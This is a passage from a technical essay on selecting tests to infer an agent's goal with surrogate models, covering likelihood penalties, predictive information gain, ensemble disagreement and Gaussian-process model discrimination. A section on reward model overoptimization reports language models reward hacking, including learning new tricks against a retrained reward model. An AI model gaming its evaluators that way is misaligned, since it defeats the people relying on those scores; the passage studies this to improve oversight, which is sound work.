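MOPO still worked well. It had a higher average score than the algorithm it builds on, which has no penalty, on 11 of 12 standard sets of recorded robot behavior. On the other set, it scored 24 against 56. Two further tasks required behavior that the recordings did not contain. In one, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to run at an angle from recordings of it running straight ahead. MOPO averaged 2,531 points on this task, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded run and 14 for the algorithm without a penalty.

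MOPO penalizes estimated error rather than unfamiliarity, so the robot could leave the recorded states wherever the model seemed reliable. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several such penalties with the dynamics model's true errors. Successful penalties tracked these errors more closely than they tracked distance from the data, and could assign high certainty to states far from the data. The bound requires a penalty that tracks error, because only the size of the error appears in its derivation.

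The scale of the penalty is still difficult to choose. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make penalty-based methods perform worse. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the scale of an ensemble's spread depends on the task, and adjusts it by conformal calibration, which uses errors on held-out data to set the size of a safety margin. The standard conformal guarantee covers only new cases drawn in the same way as the held-out ones, so it does not cover a test selected by a search. Rescaling also leaves a spread of zero at zero, so the margin still misses errors that all the ensemble members share.

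The likelihood term in ReQueST is further from a valid bound. To be one, −λ log p(x) would have to exceed the surrogate error in every candidate test, and training a generative model does not ensure this. The model may assign very low probability to a room with new wallpaper, although both surrogates predict it correctly. The value of log p for images or positions also changes with the units of measurement, so the same λ can give a bound in one set of units but not in another.

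### How a penalty removes useful tests

Goals that stay indistinguishable throughout training often differ only in unfamiliar states. In this example with four candidate rooms, a room's unfamiliarity is how far its log-likelihood falls below that of the original room. The surrogates happen to be right about the swapped doors and wrong about the mirror and the flashing lights. The last four columns give predicted disagreement minus λ times unfamiliarity.

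| Room | True disagreement | Predicted disagreement | Unfamiliarity | λ = 0 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Doors swapped | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 | **0.7** | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Mirror added | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.65 | **0.5** | −0.3 |
| Flashing lights | 0 | 0.9 | 5 | **0.9** | 0.65 | −0.1 | −4.1 |

Without a penalty, the search picks the flashing lights. It picks the swapped doors, the only useful test, only if the penalty weight λ is between about 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.2 it picks the mirror, because adding a mirror changes the room less than moving the doors does. With a stronger penalty, it picks the original room, where both goals predict the same behavior. The researcher cannot see the column of true disagreements, so they have no direct way to tell which λ is right.

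A penalty based on a tight error bound would lead to the right choice here, since the surrogates have no error in the swapped room. But a valid bound can be too loose to help. The best test has a true disagreement of 0.8, so the chosen test is guaranteed a true disagreement of at least 0.8 − 2u. This guarantee is above zero only if the researcher can bound each surrogate's error in the swapped room below 0.2.

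### Odd inputs that look likely

So far the generative model has ranked rooms by how unfamiliar they are, but real generative models can fail to do this. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained such models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the kind of images they had been trained on.

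One model, Glow, averaged 3.46 bits per pixel value on unseen images of animals and vehicles and 2.39 on house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. An image has 3,072 such values, so the unfamiliar house-number images averaged about 3,300 fewer bits each. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to animals and vehicles, so the effect depends on the pair of image sets.

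These results do not apply directly to ReQueST's digit experiment, because it measured the likelihood of a compressed code for each image, whereas Nalisnick and colleagues measured the likelihood of the image itself.

One explanation is that simple inputs get high likelihoods. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) finds a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood, and corrects the out-of-distribution score for complexity. A search with a likelihood term might therefore score a bare room as familiar even if the surrogates were trained only on cluttered ones.

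Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, offer another explanation, that the most likely point need not resemble a typical one. If a state consists of 1,000 independent standard normal numbers, the most likely state is all zeros, yet almost every state drawn from this distribution lies about 32 units away from it. They therefore compare an input's likelihood with the likelihoods of familiar inputs, and treat values that are too high as suspicious, as well as values that are too low. This method detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. More recently, Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar images by perturbing an image more strongly the less it resembles stored examples.

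### Weighting tests by the situations that matter

A researcher can choose tests by what their results would reveal about situations that matter, such as those the agent will meet in use, rather than by how familiar the tests are. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for choosing which examples to label when training a classifier. The usual method picks the example with the highest expected information gain about the model's parameters. In a simple problem with two-dimensional inputs, this method did worse than random choice when it could pick from 100,000 points. The classifier's accuracy fell as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more extreme points and the method tends to pick them.

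Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain. Written for tests of an agent, it is

EPIG(x) = Σ p*(x*) I(a ; a* | x, x*).

The sum runs over target situations x*, weighted by how much each one matters. I is the mutual information between the action a in the test and the action a* in the target situation, which is how much observing one is expected to reduce uncertainty about the other. An unusual test can still score well if it helps predict behavior in the target situations. Bickford Smith and colleagues give this as a reason not to filter candidates by likelihood, since an unlikely input may share important features with the inputs that matter.

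The new score matched or beat the usual one in the researchers' experiments. Its advantage was clearest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. It kept most of this advantage even when they drew the target situations from the pool. The new score can take more computation than the usual one, because the estimate has to cover every combination of sampled model and sampled target. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts the score to pretrained models for tabular data, which can use a new labeled example without retraining.

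For goal inference, the result depends heavily on the target situations. Every test scores zero if the targets are all copies of the original room, because both goals predict the same action there. If the targets are swapped rooms, running the agent in a swapped room scores 0.32 bits.

But the mirror room scores 0.24 bits, although its true value is zero. The formula assumes the surrogates' predictions are correct, so it treats the agent's action there as revealing its goal, and the goal does determine what the agent will do in a swapped room. In the classification experiments, the model was uncertain about its own output for extreme inputs, and the score could discount that uncertainty because resolving it would not improve any prediction that mattered. A single surrogate per goal does not represent this kind of uncertainty, so the score cannot discount it.

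## Several surrogates per goal, and the errors they share

A researcher can train several surrogates separately for the same goal, forming an ensemble. Disagreement within the ensemble gives some sign of where its predictions are wrong. All the surrogates are trained to match the same reference prediction, so where they disagree, at least one must be wrong.

### Measuring the gap against the spread

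The researcher trains M surrogates for each goal, starting each from different random weights, and has all of them predict the agent's action in every candidate test. In a room with two doors, let q̄₁(x) be the average probability of "left" across the members for the first goal, and let s₁(x) be the standard deviation of those M probabilities. This is the within-goal spread. With q̄₂ and s₂ defined in the same way for the second goal, one possible score is

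R(x) = | q̄₁(x) − q̄₂(x) | / √( s₁(x)² + s₂(x)² + c² ).

The small constant c stops a tiny gap from scoring highly just because the members happen to agree almost exactly.

With one surrogate per goal, the useless mirror room scored almost as high as the room with the doors swapped. Suppose instead that each goal has five surrogates. In the mirror room, those for "go to green" give "left" probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, while those for "go left" all give 0.9. The gap between the averages is 0.2 and the spread is 0.28, so with c at 0.1 the score is about 0.7. In the swapped room, the "go to green" surrogates give values between 0.05 and 0.15, and the score is about 7.6.

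Very small ensembles give poor estimates of the spread, and a search favors tests where the estimate is too low. Suppose a test does not separate the goals, and the members' errors are independent and normal with equal spread. With two members per goal, one such test in a thousand has a gap at least 31 times its estimated standard error, because the two predictions for each goal sometimes nearly coincide by chance, which makes the estimated error very small. With five members per goal, that multiple drops to 5.

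Pairing the surrogates across goals helps because errors common to both goals cancel in the predicted gap. The first surrogate for "go to green" and the first for "go left" can train on the same rooms from the same starting weights, the second pair on another set of rooms, and so on. The researcher then computes one gap per pair and uses the spread of those gaps. An error that shifts both members of a pair equally no longer adds to the gap or the spread.

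### What pooling the surrogates rewards

ReQueST's disagreement objective treats all its networks as one committee and selects the test that divides it most. This makes sense there because the networks all predict the same labels. If surrogates for several goals are pooled this way, the committee can split for two reasons, and only one of them is informative about the agent.

Let k be the index of an ensemble member, and let I stand for the information that the agent's action a is expected to give. Then

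I(g, k ; a | x) = I(g ; a | x) + I(k ; a | g, x).

The left side is the pooled score, the information about goal and member together. On the right are the information about the goal and the information about the member once the goal is known. To see why they add up, let H be entropy, the unpredictability of the action in bits. Write q̄ for the average prediction of all the surrogates, q̄_g for the average over goal g's members, and q_gk for the prediction of a single member. With equally likely members, the three terms are

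- pooled: H(q̄) − Σ p(g) (1/M) Σ H(q_gk)
- goal: H(q̄) − Σ p(g) H(q̄_g)
- member: Σ p(g) [ H(q̄_g) − (1/M) Σ H(q_gk) ].

Adding the last two cancels H(q̄_g) and leaves the pooled score.

The table shows this for three rooms, with two equally likely goals and two surrogates per goal. To keep the numbers simple, every surrogate is certain of its prediction. No surrogate was trained on rooms with mirrors or round doors. In both the mirror room and the round-door room, the green door is on the left, so exact planning predicts "left" under both goals.

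| Room | "Go to green" members | "Go left" members | Pooled score | About the goal | About the member | True information about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors swapped | right, right | left, left | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Mirror added | left, right | left, right | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Round doors | right, right | left, left | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

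The pooled score is the same for the swapped doors and the mirror. With more doors, the useless room can even score higher than a perfect test. If there are four doors and each goal has four members, one at each door, the pooled score is 2 bits, while a perfect test of two equally likely goals scores only 1 bit.

The goal term correctly gives the action in the mirror room a score of 0 bits, because averaging the two members gives "left" a probability of 0.5 under either goal. Disagreement within a goal pulls that goal's average toward the middle, which lowers the score without a penalty weight to tune. The researcher should use the same averages in Bayes' rule, so that running a test in the mirror room does not change the odds.

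Statisticians make the same split when they choose experiments to compare models, with models in place of goals and unknown parameters in place of ensemble members. Kleinegesse and Gutmann (2021), in *Gradient-based Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models using Mutual Information Lower Bounds*, treat information about the model, about its parameters, and about both as separate aims. When the aim is information about the model, they average over the parameters. According to *Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* (2018), information about the model alone is the most popular criterion for telling models apart.

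The combined score is sometimes the right one. *Sequential Experimental Design for Predator-Prey Functional Response Experiments* (Moffat, Hainy and colleagues, 2019) uses it to decide how many prey to offer a predator, because the researchers want to know both which of four models describes the predator's feeding and how long the predator takes to handle each prey. Handling time is a fact about the animal, whereas which of five surrogates is accurate is a fact about the researcher's software, and an exact computation can settle it without running the agent.

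### An error that every member makes

In the room with round doors, both "go to green" surrogates make the same error about the doors. The "go left" surrogates don't depend on what the doors look like, so the error does not cancel between the goals. The score is 1 bit, and the surrogates for each goal agree with each other, so the researcher gets no warning of the error. When the agent goes left, Bayes' rule eliminates "go to green", although an agent with that goal would also have gone left.

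A better formula would not help, because the surrogates make exactly the same predictions here as in the room with the doors swapped. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the general result for panels of AI judges that score answers. Each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so no one can detect an error that all the judges share from the scores alone.

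Their analysis also gives the value of extra members when errors are partly shared. If each of M members has error variance σ² and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² ( 1/M + ρ (M − 1)/M ).

An ensemble of M members whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ is worth M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ) independent members, which approaches 1/ρ as M grows. Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were together worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1.8. The judges may be worth somewhat more than these figures, because the study measured their errors against another judge, and that judge's own mistakes look like errors shared by all the others.

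### Reward models under optimization

The best measurements of shared errors under a search come from language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. The reward model is a quick substitute for human judgment, as a surrogate is for exact planning. Reward hacking occurs when the language model gets high scores with answers that people don't like. These experiments concern answer quality, so they are an analogy for goal inference, but the search selects for errors in the same way.

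Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

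As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the change in the gold score fits

R(d) = d (α − β d).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the original ones. For best-of-n, that divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies gave better gold scores. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

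If the proxy's error were independent normal noise, the expected gold score would follow the shrinkage formula derived earlier and keep rising with the proxy score. The gold score fell instead, so Gao and colleagues conclude that something besides such noise was also involved. Errors of very unequal size can cause such a fall, as in the earlier example, where the highest predictions came from 10 badly predicted states.

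### Five reward models in place of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried ensembles as a remedy in a similar setup. They trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some experiments they also flipped 25 percent of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

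With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 percent over the average single model, and by up to about 75 percent with flipped labels. Ensembles that used the lowest score or a variance penalty showed no over-optimization. Those that used the mean did when the labels were noisy, because one member that badly overrates an answer can raise the average enough for that answer to be selected.

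Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious scores reduced over-optimization but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance. With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean, but only about 20 percent when it trained with the variance penalty. So without the variance penalty, training moved toward answers on which the members disagreed.

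For choosing tests, the equivalent of using the lowest score is using the smallest gap between any surrogate for one goal and any surrogate for the other. This gap is 1 in the swapped room and 0 in the mirror room, but it is also 1 in the room with round doors.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with real human preferences. They pretrained five language models with different seeds, then fine-tuned five reward models from each. This gave 25 reward models per task and model size, all about equally accurate on familiar data. The table shows how often the answer chosen by best-of-n sampling beat one from the original model, according to a larger reward model.

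| Reward model (3 billion parameters per member) | Summaries, n = 64 | Dialogue, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a separate language model as a judge. By its judgments, both kinds of ensemble again did better than single models, but for dialogue the two kinds did not differ significantly.

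When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its pick an average score of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave the same summaries an average of 2.63, and models from other pretraining runs gave them 2.35. An ensemble that shares its pretraining would therefore detect less than half of the overestimate that the other runs revealed (0.25 of 0.53). These scores don't measure how much error all 25 models shared.

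Some of the shared errors are visible in the answers. After reinforcement learning, about half of the dialogue answers were lists, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was quality. When the reward was factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. The ensemble had these tendencies because all or most of its members did.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may make the same extrapolation error. If so, this is a problem for goal inference, where the useful tests are often unlike the training data.

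The closest study to choosing tests is Gleave and Irving's from 2022. Afrin and Shihab report that using ensemble disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label did not produce better reward models in that study than choosing at random. The estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error.

### How the finding stands in 2026

The experiments of 2022 and 2023 used models that are small and old by current standards, but later work has also found that ensembles help and that they do not remove the errors their members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimizing the average of n reward models approaches the result of optimizing the true reward, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√n, but such a result requires the models' errors to average out.

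Real evaluators often don't meet that condition. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to satisfy four evaluators: itself and three models from other developers. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' average score kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab tested every combination of five judges on 120 such problems, with up to 32 candidate answers each. Using all five raised the share of selected answers that were correct by about 3 percentage points over single judges. It more clearly reduced how much the scores overstated the selected answers' quality. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores reliably selected better answers than the plain mean. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems, so these comparisons rest on few correct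 answers.

Correcting known errors is not enough either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) collected the tricks that a language model had used against a reward model and trained a new reward model on examples of them. The language model learned to exploit the new reward model too, mostly with different tricks.

### Where different errors come from

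Of the ways to vary the members, changing the fine-tuning seed takes the least compute, and it produced the smallest gains in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Changing the pretraining seed produced larger gains. That seed also determined which part of the text collection each model was trained on, so the results don't show whether the larger gains came from the initial weights or the data.

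A researcher could instead give each member a separate share of the training data, but each member would then learn from less data. Coste and colleagues trained all their members on the full data set for this reason. This is less of a problem for goal surrogates whose training rooms come from a generator, which can make new rooms for each member. But if the generator never makes mirrors or round doors, no member will have seen one, whatever its seed.

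Different architectures and developers seem the most promising source of variety, but the measured benefit is modest. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent, and a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8.

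Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, even if they come from different developers. Replacing weak surrogates with better ones may therefore reduce the total number of errors but increase the proportion that the ensemble can't detect.

Studies from 2026 give a similar picture:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones.
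- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates. On its main data set, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. If the biases of 15 models had been independent, averaging would have reduced them by a factor of 3.9, but it did not reduce them at all. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others.
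- *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) expected a judge from a second model family to make different mistakes. Instead, it made nearly the same ones as the largest judge from the first family. Pairing a judge that was reluctant to give verdicts with a decisive one did more to vary the errors.

All of these are language models that learned from similar text, and nobody has made the same measurements on surrogates for an agent's goal. Still, the results suggest measuring how similar the members' errors are on tests with reference predictions, rather than inferring it from how the members were built. Even if their errors have a low correlation on those tests, the correlation may be higher in unfamiliar rooms.

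### Goals times members

Training an ensemble of five surrogates for each of ten goals takes 50 runs, compared with 10 for one surrogate per goal. Training an agent for every goal in every one of 10,000 tests would take 100,000 runs, 2,000 times as many as the ensembles need. Scoring those tests with the ensembles takes 500,000 surrogate predictions. If the members of an ensemble differ in their pretraining, all the goals can share the same five pretrained networks, so pretraining, which takes the most compute, doesn't grow with the number of goals.

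An ensemble takes less compute if its members share most of a network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three small output layers to one reward model and found less over-optimization than with a single output. Such members can differ only in how they use the features the shared network computes. If that network represents a round green door and a round gray door identically, no output layer can score them differently.

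Another option is LoRA, which gives each member its own small set of trainable adjustments throughout a shared network. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison that found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than separate output layers. The members still start from the same pretrained network, and that shared starting point limited the fine-tuned ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues. Averaging the members' weights into one network means predictions take even less computation and can make them more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, but it leaves no within-goal spread for scoring tests.

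## Making prediction uncertainty part of each hypothesis: rival drug models

With an ensemble, a researcher infers uncertainty from the spread of several predictions. Some surrogates output a mean and a variance instead, and the researcher can include that variance in the hypothesis the surrogate represents. Olofsson, Deisenroth and Misener (2018), in *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches*, do this for rival scientific models. Their motivating example is drug development, where researchers may have several models of how the body absorbs and removes a drug but too few data to choose between them. One experiment takes 8 to 24 hours in mice and rats and 12 to 100 hours in monkeys and people, so researchers need to choose the next one carefully.

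Each rival model, usually a system of differential equations, corresponds to a goal hypothesis, and a measurement corresponds to the agent's action. Running a model's original code gives the reference prediction. The classical methods for choosing experiments also require the derivatives of each prediction with respect to the model's parameters, which old simulation code rarely provides. An earlier method based on random sampling took six days to compute two sets of predictions for four models. Choosing an experiment took minutes with surrogates, which approximate the original models.

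### A surrogate with error bars

The surrogates are Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. The researcher narrows each distribution down by running the original code at some inputs. For any new input, the Gaussian process then gives a normal distribution whose mean is the prediction and whose variance is the surrogate variance.

The kernel, a formula for how closely the outputs at two inputs are related, determines how fast the uncertainty grows away from a run. With the most common kernel, outputs at inputs a distance r apart have correlation

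c = exp(−r² / 2λ²),

where λ is the length scale. Suppose outputs have mean 0 and variance 1 before any runs, and a single run returns the value 2. At a distance r from that run, the prediction is 2c and the surrogate variance is 1 − c². With λ = 1, this gives:

| Distance from the run | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.99 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

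With many runs, the same calculation uses matrices. For a given kernel, the variance depends on where the runs were but not on their results. It reflects an assumption about smoothness rather than measured prediction error. The researcher usually sets λ to the value that best fits the runs.

### Adding up the variances

Surrogate variance is one of three reasons why a measurement may differ from a model's prediction. The others are measurement noise and uncertainty about the model's parameters, which the researcher has to estimate from a few noisy measurements. For a model with one parameter, the total variance in experiment x is

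v(x) = σ² + s²(x) + b(x)² w.

Here σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, s²(x) is the surrogate variance, b(x) is how much the prediction changes per unit change in the parameter, and w is the variance of the parameter estimate. The last term is valid when the prediction depends almost linearly on the parameter near the best estimate.

Suppose σ² is 0.04, the surrogate variance is 0.12, b is 2 and the parameter has a standard deviation of 0.15. The total variance is 0.04 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5. A measurement 1 unit from the prediction is then 2 standard deviations away. Without the surrogate variance, it would be 2.8 standard deviations away and count much more heavily against the model.

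The mean and the total variance make up the model's predictive distribution. Olofsson and colleagues use this distribution both to choose the next experiment and to judge the models afterwards. More experiments reduce the parameter term of the variance, but reducing the surrogate term requires more runs of the original code.

Applying the sum of the noise and surrogate variances to each measurement separately overstates the evidence when the researcher repeats an experiment, because only the measurement noise averages out. Suppose two models both actually predict 0, but one surrogate wrongly predicts 1, and each model has a noise variance of 0.5 and a surrogate variance of 0.5. If ten measurements average 0 and the researcher applies Bayes' rule to each one separately with a variance of 1, the odds against the model with the faulty surrogate reach about 150 to 1. Treating the surrogate error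 as the same in all ten measurements gives odds of about 2.5 to 1, and more repetitions can't raise this above about 2.7 to 1.

### Scores that reward uncertainty

Box and Hill proposed the best-known score for such experiments in 1967. For two models with probabilities π₁ and π₂, predicted means m₁ and m₂, and total variances v₁ and v₂, it is

B(x) = π₁π₂ [ v₁/v₂ + v₂/v₁ − 2 + (m₁ − m₂)² (1/v₁ + 1/v₂) ].

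With more than two models, the total score is the sum of the scores for all pairs. The last part of the formula is the squared gap between the predictions, which counts for less when the variances are large. The first part depends only on the ratio of the variances. It is zero when they are equal and grows without limit as one becomes larger relative to the other.

In experiment A, the two models predict the same mean, with variances of 1 and 4. Without the factor π₁π₂, which is the same for both experiments, A's Box–Hill score is 1/4 + 4 − 2 = 2.25. In experiment B, the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, so the score is 2. Choosing the experiment with the higher score therefore selects A, where the models differ only in how uncertain their predictions are. If the larger variance in A were 100, its score would be about 98.

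Half the Box–Hill score, weighted by the models' probabilities, is an upper bound on the expected information gain in natural units. For equally probable models, the bound is higher for A (0.41 bits) than for B (0.36 bits), but the actual expected gain is lower for A (0.13 bits) than for B (0.16 bits). *GPdoemd* (Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a software package for the same method, cites an earlier objection that maximizing an upper bound is a strange way to look for information. The actual gain has no closed formula for normal distributions, which is one reason researchers use substitutes.

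The paper describes several ways to rank A and B, and they give different rankings. The table assumes equally probable models with the same number of parameters and a measurement noise variance of 1.

| Score | A: equal means, variances 1 and 4 | B: means 1 apart, variances 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gap (Hunter and Reiner) | 0 | 1 |
| Box–Hill | 2.25 | 2 |
| Buzzi-Ferraris | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Akaike weights | 0.50 | 0.62 |
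| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Expected information gain | 0.13 bits | 0.16 bits |

The squared gap ignores uncertainty altogether, so it would also pick experiments where the surrogates are unreliable. The Buzzi-Ferraris score for two models is

[ 2σ² + (m₁ − m₂)² ] / (v₁ + v₂).

Additional surrogate variance always lowers an experiment's score. If no experiment scores well above 1, the researcher can stop, because the predicted differences are too small to separate the models. Akaike weights are at their minimum of 0.50 in A. The Jensen–Rényi divergence is related to the expected information gain but, unlike it, has a closed formula.

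*Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* (Yousefi, Pronzato and colleagues, 2022) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to derive a score with the same variance ratios as Box–Hill. It also lists variants without the ratios, all of which would give A a score of zero, but does not pursue them.

The 0.13 bits for A are calculated correctly. If the extra variance comes from the surrogate, the second model's reference prediction may be far from the first's, and a measurement could then tell the models apart. The two predictions may also be the same, in which case the experiment can't distinguish the models. Running the original code at that input would show which is true before anyone performs the experiment.

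### Four reaction models

Olofsson and colleagues first tested the method on four chemical reaction models whose derivatives are easy to calculate. This let them compare the surrogates with the classical analytical method, which uses each model's exact formula. They simulated all the data from one of the four models. Each run started with five random experiments and allowed up to 40 more, and they completed 500 runs per method.

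They judged the models in three ways. With Bayes' rule, a run ends when one model's probability is close to 1. Akaike weights work similarly but penalize extra parameters. A chi-squared test checks each model separately and rejects it if the measurements lie too far from its predictions, given the model's variance. A run is inconclusive if this test rejects every model or if the experiments run out. In the table, the number before each arrow is for the analytical method and the number after it is for the surrogates.

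| Choice of experiments, judging method | Correct (%) | True model rejected (%) | Inconclusive (%) | Additional experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box–Hill, Bayes' rule | 86.4 → 95.6 | 13.6 → 4.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.60 → 4.31 |
| Akaike weights for both | 62.4 → 88.6 | 37.6 → 11.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.08 → 2.72 |
| Buzzi-Ferraris, chi-squared | 64.2 → 47.4 | 5.0 → 4.8 | 30.8 → 47.8 | 2.87 → 2.23 |
| Random, Bayes' rule | 59.0 → 69.6 | 40.6 → 30.4 | 0.4 → 0 | 3.43 → 10.99 |
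| Random, chi-squared | 85.8 → 83.6 | 4.4 → 4.8 | 9.8 → 11.6 | 10.39 → 10.02 |

With the Box–Hill score and Bayes' rule, the surrogates led to about a third as many wrong rejections but required 1.7 more experiments on average. Wider predictive distributions should have this effect, because each measurement then changes the odds less. The chi-squared results are harder to explain. Wider distributions make it harder to reject a model, which could leave more runs undecided, but the average number of experiments fell. That average may be low because only the easier runs ended in success.

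### What the surrogate variance contributed

Replacing a model with a surrogate adds surrogate variance, but it also changes the mean prediction and its derivatives, and therefore the estimated parameter uncertainty. Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues say the added variance may explain the more cautious results. Testing this would require removing the variance while leaving the rest of the surrogate unchanged, and the 2018 drug-model study includes no such run.

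In the rows for random experiments, the surrogates could not affect which experiments took place, yet the success rate under Bayes' rule still rose by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 9.2 points when the Box–Hill score chose the experiments. At least some of the benefit therefore came from more cautious judging. Sloman and colleagues found the same when they raised the assumed noise in their straight-line model.

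The surrogate variance may also have compensated for an unrelated error. According to *GPdoemd*, which includes the same results, a run under Bayes' rule ends when a model's probability reaches 99.9 percent. If the predictive distributions were correct, such a rule should be wrong well under 1 percent of the time on average. The analytical method, which has no surrogate error, was wrong 13.6 percent of the time. Its distributions were probably too narrow because it estimated four parameters from only a handful of experiments and assumed that predictions change linearly with those parameters. Any added variance would have helped widen them, whether or not it tracked a surrogate's errors.

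The improvement was also absent from other simulations in *GPdoemd*. For four models of ammonia production, with the Box–Hill score and Bayes' rule, the analytical method succeeded 81 percent of the time and the surrogates 86 percent, each with about 20 additional experiments. In the harder version of a study on mixing fluids, the analytical method succeeded 75 percent of the time and the surrogates 71 percent.

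Changing how the researchers calculated the effect of parameter uncertainty made a much larger difference. When they allowed for curvature in the predictions instead of assuming straight lines, success with surrogates rose to 96 percent for ammonia and the number of experiments fell to 6.3. In the mixing study, the same change reduced success to 16 percent. The researchers suspect that the structure of the ammonia models favored those with the fewest parameters, one of which had generated the data.

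### Two models that hardly differ

The second study in the 2018 paper used four models of a biochemical network, similar in structure to models of drugs in the body. Each has ten parameters and predicts the concentrations of nine chemicals, two of which the simulated experimenter can measure. The experimenter chooses the starting concentrations of those two and when to measure them. Olofsson and colleagues started each run with 20 random measurements and allowed up to 100 more.

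Most runs did not reach a conclusion. With the Box–Hill score and Bayes' rule, 15.9 percent identified the true model, 7.9 percent rejected it and 76.2 percent remained undecided. With the chi-squared test, 90.5 percent were inconclusive. The true model and one rival differ only in which of two reactions a chemical slows, and their predictions for the two measured concentrations often differed by less than the measurement noise. When the researchers removed that rival, the success rate rose to 89.5 percent with Bayes' rule and 77.2 percent with the chi-squared test.

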